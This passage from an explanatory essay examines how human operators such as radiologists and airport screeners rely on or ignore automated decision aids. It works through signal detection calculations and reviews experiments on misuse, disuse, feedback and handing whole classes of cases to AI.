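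Personal investment makes people more likely to rely on their own judgement, which harms results when the machine is better than they are and helps when it is worse. An organisation that persuades its staff to care less about their own performance may reduce disuse of a good aid, but it should expect more misuse if the aid deteriorates.

How a report presents the scores might affect this. "You made 40 errors and the software made 20" sounds like the result of a contest. For the radiologist with the two scanners, the hospital could instead write that following the software on images from the new scanner would have cut their errors from 40 to 12. This is just as accurate, and it leaves the radiologist with a job to do. It might also reduce intent errors, but this is a guess. Accurate feedback can correct operators' beliefs about themselves and the aid, but they still have to decide how to act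 on it, and they may care about more than accuracy.

### When managers see the scores

Operators may care what their manager thinks of them. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers knew they might get a contract extension, depending on an HR evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often, and their performance fell measurably.

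In an earlier online experiment by Almog (2025), participants also ignored AI advice and performed worse because of how others might see them, even though those opinions did not affect their pay.

In both experiments, the observer could see or judge how people used the AI. There seems to be no published experiment on what happens when managers instead see a score that compares a worker with the machine. Workers who want to look capable might avoid the aid, as those in Almog's experiment did. But if the manager sees only the accuracy of final decisions, workers could raise their scores by copying an aid that is more accurate than they are. Radiologists who fear a lawsuit have a similar reason to agree with the software.

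Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to show operators their own comparisons with the software and to give their managers only department totals. It takes years to compare one radiologist's sensitivity with the software's, so a manager with individual scores could easily mistake bad luck for poor work. However, a manager who sees only totals may not find out which radiologist needs help.

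Airports would be a good place to study this because they already record how many inserted threats each screener detects. An airport could run its aid on the same altered images, give every screener a comparison with the aid, and show supervisors the comparisons for a randomly chosen group of screeners. It could then use its records to check whether supervision changed how often screeners followed the aid or how many threats they found.

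## Choosing once between oneself and the aid, and deciding case by case

Overall scores are enough for someone who must choose once between their own answers and the aid's, as the students in the coupon experiments did. Most operators in the field decide case by case, and overall scores help them much less.

### What the coupon choice measured

Letting the students choose once whether their own answers or the aid's would earn the coupons is a clean way to measure reliance. The researchers knew how many errors the student and the aid had each made, so they knew which choice was better, and every student had already answered without the aid's help.

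The single choice is also a coarse measure, because each participant gave only one yes-or-no answer after 200 slides. Participants had little incentive to choose well. If they erred on 20% of trials and the aid on 10%, choosing the aid was worth only about 50 cents more, and luck could easily outweigh that difference. If their errors were independent, the aid would earn more than the participant over ten trials about 62% of the time, and the same or less the other 38%.

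The experiment counted anyone who rejected a superior aid as disusing it, whether they had misjudged the aid or preferred to be judged on their own work. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguished these two sources of disuse, but they cannot be separated by observing one choice at one level of payment. Varying the payment for a correct answer would help. If disuse fell sharply when a correct answer earned five dollars, pride or fairness probably caused much of it. If disuse hardly changed, the students had more likely misjudged the aid or themselves.

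### Two changes at once

In the Army experiments, people seemed to misuse an aid that answered first and disuse one that answered second. The timing may not be the reason, because the two versions also differed in other ways.

| | Version that showed misuse | Version that showed disuse |
|---|---|---|
| When the aid answered | Before the participant | After the participant's answer and confidence rating |
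| How the researchers measured reliance | Errors on slides the aid got wrong, compared with errors on slides it got right | One choice between self and aid, after all 200 slides |
| Possible amounts of reliance | Any amount, varying from slide to slide | All or nothing |
| Information about accuracy | The aid's accuracy, early in the session | For some participants, both error totals at the end |

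Nobody can say how much of the reversal came from the delay and how much from the new measure. A student could easily rely on the detector for the hardest slides and still want to be paid for their own work, which would be misuse by the first measure and disuse by the second.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing half the participants the aid's answer before they give their own and the other half after, then taking both measurements from everyone. If those who saw the aid's answer first also chose themselves over the aid at the end, the timing did not cause the reversal. A 2006 experiment gives some reason to expect this result. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), who cite it in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, report that people depended on an aid to a similar extent whether its cue came before or after the image. The comparison is not quite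 the same, because in both cases the cue came before the participant's answer.

If the aid's decisions are always hidden from the operator, the confound is harder to avoid, because researchers can then measure reliance only by whether the operator chooses the aid or themselves for a whole run of cases.

### What an operator could gain by seeing every answer

Hiding the answers limits the operator to the accuracy of the better source. To find out how much this reduces accuracy, we need to know how well an operator could do by weighing each answer perfectly. We can calculate this using signal detection theory.

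Suppose each photograph gives the operator an impression, expressed as a number, of how likely it is to contain a soldier. Photographs with a soldier tend to produce higher numbers than those without, but the two groups overlap, because a bush can look more like a soldier than a well-camouflaged soldier does. Researchers usually assume that the numbers in each group follow a bell curve and that both curves are equally wide. The distance between the curves' centres, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it describes how well the operator can tell the two groups apart.

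The operator also needs a cut-off, and answers "present" whenever the impression is above it. Lowering the cut-off catches more soldiers and produces more false alarms, but leaves d′ unchanged. If H is the share of soldiers the operator detects and F the share of empty slides they wrongly call "present", then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. An operator who is right about 80% of both kinds of slide has H = 0.8 and F = 0.2, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. For an aid that is right about 90% of both kinds, d′ is 2.56.

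Now suppose that half the slides contain a soldier and that the 90% aid answers "present". Before the operator even looks at the photograph, the odds are 9 to 1 that there is a soldier in it. An ideal operator will answer "absent" only if the photograph itself points the other way by more than 9 to 1. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the cut-off that achieves this:

c = ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d′,

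where p is the probability of a soldier given the aid's answer, d′ is the operator's own, and c is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves. Without an aid, this operator's cut-off would be 0. After "present" it drops to ln(0.1/0.9) ÷ 1.68, or −1.31, and after "absent" it rises to +1.31.

With these cut-offs, the operator is right about 98.4% of the slides the aid gets right and 32.1% of those it gets wrong. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.984 + 0.1 × 0.321, or about 92%. The same calculation for other aids shows how much an operator with 80% accuracy loses if they can only choose once:

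| Aid alone | Better of the two alone | Ideal case-by-case use | Lost by choosing once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 82.7% | 2.7 points |
| 80% | 80% | 86.3% | 6.3 points |
| 90% | 90% | 91.8% | 1.8 points |
| 97% | 97% | 97.2% | 0.2 points |

Hiding the aid's decisions does the most harm when the operator and the aid are equally good, because a second opinion is then as valuable as the first. When the aid is far better, the operator seldom has good enough grounds to overrule it, so hiding its decisions does almost no harm.

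These figures assume that the operator's errors are unrelated to the aid's. If both tend to miss the same well-hidden soldiers, a second opinion adds less, so the operator loses less by choosing once instead of deciding case by case. But if the aid reported the exact strength of its evidence as well as a yes or no, an ideal operator could reach about 94% with the 90% aid and 88% with the 80% aid.

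### When ideal use looks like misuse

The ideal operator in this example misjudges 68% of the slides that the 90% aid gets wrong, but only 2% of those it gets right. Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse by errors on the slides the aid got wrong, so by their measure the ideal operator would be misusing the aid heavily.

Yet no other way of using this aid produces more correct answers. An operator who doubted the aid more would accept fewer of its mistakes but reject more of its correct answers, which are nine times as common. An operator who ignored the aid would be wrong about 20% of the slides in both groups. They would seem to favour neither misuse nor disuse, but would make more than twice as many errors as the ideal operator.

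On the researchers' scale, where .5 means guessing, the ideal operator would score about .74 for misuse and .001 for disuse, as long as their confidence ratings matched the true odds. The students' scores, .27 and .13, are much closer together. If we treat these averages as one person's results, and again assume unrelated errors, the scores match those of someone who weighed the aid's answers as if it were right only about 56% of the time. Even the worst of the three aids was right more often than that.

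So the researchers may have reported disuse as misuse. The estimate is rough because it averages over many students and three aids. But if some slides were hard for both the students and the aid, the students would have erred more often on the aid's mistakes even without relying on it, so they would have relied on it even less than estimated.

### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's actual performance with an aid to the performance that different ways of using it would have produced. In three experiments, 113 participants judged whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The researchers told them that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they could disagree with it. Participants learned after every image whether their answer was right.

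They were right about 84% of the time without the aid and about 90% with it. They would have scored 93% by copying the aid every time, and an ideal operator with their ability could have reached about 95%.

In one of the strategies compared, which the researchers call "best decides", the person makes a single correct choice, ignoring the aid if they are better than it and otherwise always deferring to it. In two of the three experiments, participants were clearly worse at telling the images apart than they would have been with this strategy, and in the third the difference narrowly missed the researchers' threshold. In two experiments the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, but participants did no better with it. Awarding five points for each correct answer and deducting five for each error did not help much either.

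Hiding a 93% aid's answers and adopting them all would in theory have lowered these participants' accuracy by about two percentage points, but it would actually have raised it by about three, because they used the visible answers so poorly. An organisation's loss from hiding an aid's answers therefore depends on how its operators would really have used them.

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* describes an experiment with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved performance and the worst did not, but participants came close to making the best possible use of the worst aid and used the better ones very inefficiently. People seem to give a modest amount of weight to almost any aid. That is about right for the 60% aid, whose odds of being right are only 1.5 to 1, but too little for the 96% aid, whose odds are 24 to 1.

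*Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) extended this to task difficulty by giving 127 people easier and harder tasks, with aids of differing reliability. Participants consistently fell short of the ideal, and fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

A harder task should make people rely on the aid more. The formula for the cut-off divides by the operator's own d′, so weaker evidence from the image calls for a larger shift. An operator who alone is right 80% of the time should move the cut-off by 1.31 after an answer from a 90%-accurate aid, while one who is right only 70% of the time should move it by about 2.1. Participants did not adjust enough for either the aid's quality or the task's difficulty. This may also explain why the aid's accuracy did not affect the pattern of errors in the Army experiment.

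People may weigh some second opinions less badly than others. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people paired with a fairly accurate aid were much less efficient than people paired with another person. Perhaps a partner's confidence is easier to judge when the two can talk. All of these studies used laboratory tasks, though, and an experienced radiologist may weigh software's advice differently from a student sorting dots.

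### How reliance changes with use

Most such experiments last under an hour, whereas operators may use the same aid for years. Reliance can change a great deal even over a short session. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 university students steer a cursor with a joystick while also checking four photographs for a human figure. The students could see only one task at a time. An aid announced "danger" or "safe", and they could either switch to the photographs to check or accept the announcement without checking. They completed 100 ten-second trials and received feedback on each.

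The aid was correct in 70% of its alarms and 84% of its all-clears. Participants accepted 29% of alarms without checking in the first 25 trials and 54% in the last 25. For all-clears, the share rose from 44% to 65%.

Few participants came to trust the aid about half or two-thirds of the time, although those averages suggest that everyone did. In the last quarter of the session, 16 of the 41 accepted more than 90% of alarms without checking, and another 15 accepted fewer than 10% that way. For all-clears, 20 accepted more than 90% without checking and 6 accepted fewer than 10%. Most participants had in effect decided once whether the aid was good enough to rely on. A department that looked only at its average agreement with an aid could therefore miss two opposite habits, even if that average was close to the aid's reliability.

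Accepting the aid's answers without checking them was not necessarily misuse here. Participants' scores for detecting figures stayed about the same, while their steering scores rose from 156 to 202, probably because they spent more time on steering. The aid helped mainly by saving them from looking at the photographs.

Trials of decision aids rarely allow for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They propose estimating four effects separately. Invented figures for radiologists show how these differ:

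| Situation today | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had the aid | 80% |
| Has the aid for the first time | 86% |
| Has had the aid all year and still has it | 83% |
| Has had the aid all year and loses it today | 77% |

The *global* effect, a gain of 3 points, is the difference between always having the aid and never having it. It is the sum of an *immediate* effect (+6) from seeing the aid for the first time and a *habituation* effect (−3) from getting used to it. The *skilling* effect (−3 here) is the change in unaided work after a year with the aid. It could also be positive, if radiologists learned from the software.

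A short trial of these radiologists would measure the 6 points but miss the decline. A longer trial that switched the aid on and off at random from case to case could also mislead, because the radiologists' unaided reading would already have got worse. If occasional use had the same effects as constant use, that trial would compare 83% with 77% and show a gain of 6 points, twice the real gain.

The Wisconsin bail trial randomised hearings in this way. Wang and Baiocchi report that researchers tested the trial for effects carrying over from one decision to the next and found none, but acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect them.

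Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead. Some always have the aid, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. Comparing those who have just lost the aid with those who never had it, for example, gives the skilling effect. Precision then depends on the number of operators, so the estimates are noisier, and a hospital with four radiologists could learn very little. The method also assumes that the aid stays the same throughout, which makers of commercial software seldom promise.

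### Giving whole classes of cases to the aid

An organisation makes a similar one-time choice when it lets an aid decide a whole class of cases. The hospital in the two-scanner example, in the discussion of feedback, did this and got much of the benefit of case-by-case reliance without needing anyone to judge individual answers well.

An organisation is in some ways better placed than an operator to make this choice. It can pool results from all its operators, so it collects enough cases sooner. It also has less reason to care whether the credit goes to a person or a machine. But it has to define the classes beforehand.

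A class can also depend on the aid's own answer. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this in a simulated subway checkpoint where 30 of every 100 bags contained a forbidden item such as a knife. In one mode, the system hid every bag it judged safe, and participants checked the rest. With the 90% reliable version, they had to check 34 of every 100 bags, and 3 of the 30 forbidden items were in hidden bags. With the 70% version, they had to check 42, and 9 forbidden items were in hidden bags. Even a perfect screener could therefore find at most 90% of the forbidden items with the better system and 70% with the worse one.

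Participants seemed to understand this. In interviews, those with the 70% system called the mode unacceptable, while those with the 90% system grew more confident in it. Zhou did not compare this mode's accuracy with that of the other modes, because its participants judged a different set of bags.

Real luggage contains far fewer weapons, which changes the trade-off. Suppose 10 bags in 100,000 contain a weapon, and the aid correctly classifies 90% of the bags with weapons and 90% of those without. It would clear about 90,000 bags without a screener seeing them, and one of those bags would contain a weapon. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely a screener would have been to find that one weapon among 90,000 bags, and on whether having fewer bags to check would make screeners more careful with the remaining 10,000.

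In another mode, participants saw every bag with the aid's label, "danger" or "safe". Their d′ was then about 70% higher than the aid's when the aid was 70% reliable, 41% higher at 80% and only 11% higher at 90%. As in the calculation for the soldier task, a person adds less to a better aid. But each figure comes from just six people. Zhou also excluded someone for being less accurate than the aid, taking this as a sign that they had misunderstood the task. Many people in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments also did worse than the aid, so the exclusion overstates the human contribution.

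A choice that was right when the organisation made it can also become wrong later. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes how operators must infer a silent loss of reliability from sparse and partly random signs of error. Once nobody checks a class of cases, operators no longer see even those signs.

### Beating both the operator and the aid

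Before handing over a class of cases, an organisation should compare the operator using the aid with the operator alone and with the aid alone. Many evaluations make only the first comparison, which can show that the aid helps the operator but not that the operator using it does better than the aid alone.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, made both comparisons with data from two earlier studies, which covered four settings with chest X-rays and two with suspected melanoma, a skin cancer. In 8,723 readings, clinicians had estimated the probability of disease with and without AI. The researchers scored each estimate as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the disease was present and 0 if not. If the disease was present, an estimate of 70% would score 0.91 and an estimate of 90% would score 0.99.

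In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone and lower than the AI alone. The gain over clinicians alone ranged from 0.002 to 0.084, and in two of the chest X-ray settings it could easily be due to chance. The difference from the AI alone was more consistent, ranging from 0.014 to 0.033. Explanations of the AI's answers did not eliminate this difference for melanoma.

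This scoring rewards people for stating the right degree of confidence, which software may do better than doctors. A radiologist who says 70% when they should say 90% may still order the right test. The results therefore measure the quality of the estimates more than the quality of the decisions that would have followed. The results also come from reader studies, in which no patient was waiting for the result.

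A person and an aid can also do better together than either does alone. Khosravi and Huo cite a programming benchmark in which an AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and people working with the agent solved 31.11%. The benchmark's designers had chosen tasks that called for collaboration. Such gains are possible when each side can do something the other can't. If both do the same job and one does it much better, the other has less to add.

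Once an organisation has introduced an aid, it usually sees only the results of the person and the aid working together. Khosravi and Huo propose redoing a random selection of cases with the person alone or the aid alone. Their method selects a case more often if its missing result is hard to predict, if the pair's results are close to those of the person or aid working alone, or if redoing the case costs less. The probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost, so a case that costs four times as much to redo is selected half as often, other things being equal. In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, the method correctly identified the pair as better than both in 77.1% of runs, against 65.1% for a standard method. When the two comparisons were equally hard, it did worse than the standard method (39.1% against 44.4%).

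A hospital that uses delayed display may hardly need such replays, because it can make both comparisons from its stored answers as soon as it learns which patients had cancer. But even careful first answers are a fair baseline only if using the software has not changed how well radiologists read without it.

### Objections to removing the human

Emanuel and colleagues argue in a 2026 JAMA article that AI alone may soon give better care than physicians using AI in five kinds of mental work, including diagnosis and choosing tests. epocrates' synopsis of the article, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), gives some of the evidence. In one study, GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who used it. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that collaboration improved results when people were better than the AI and made them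 worse when the AI was better.

One would expect that pattern if people give too little weight to good aids. It also suggests that an organisation could divide cases by class, keeping people in charge where they judge better than the aid, and could consider handing over the classes where they are clearly worse.

Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians there. Khosravi and Huo found evidence to the contrary with chest X-rays, although they measured stated probabilities rather than diagnoses. A hospital cannot settle this from the literature and would need to test its own software on its own patients.

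Nearly all the evidence for going further comes from written cases and simulations, in which somebody has already collected the relevant facts. A real patient may leave out a symptom or misunderstand a question, and exchanges between patients and AI are a known weak point. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. One runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. These interests don't make their argument wrong, but they are a reason to want evidence from people with less to gain.

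The age of the evidence is a weaker objection. Most of the studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced, often without preparing them for the medical task, so their results may well understate what AI can do now. Better models would strengthen the case for using AI alone for diagnosis, but would not by themselves show that it works with live patients.

Other obstacles have little to do with accuracy. Health insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and liability and regulatory rules are written on the assumption that a person is supervising. These rules could change, but for now, if a hospital removed the radiologist, it might get better answers that nobody was entitled to act on.

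Average accuracy can also hide important differences between errors. An aid that makes half as many mistakes as a radiologist may still make a few that no radiologist would, such as overlooking a large and obvious tumour. If the aid alone examines a class of cases, nobody will catch those mistakes.

Finally, the choice is harder to reverse in a hospital than in the laboratory. A student who regretted choosing the detector had lost a few coupons. Radiologists who stop reading a class of images may lose the skill to read them, and the hospital would discover this only when it needed them again. As a precaution, the hospital could keep sending a random sample of the class, perhaps one case in twenty, to a radiologist who reads it without the aid. That would preserve some of the skill and give the hospital a current human score to compare with the aid's.
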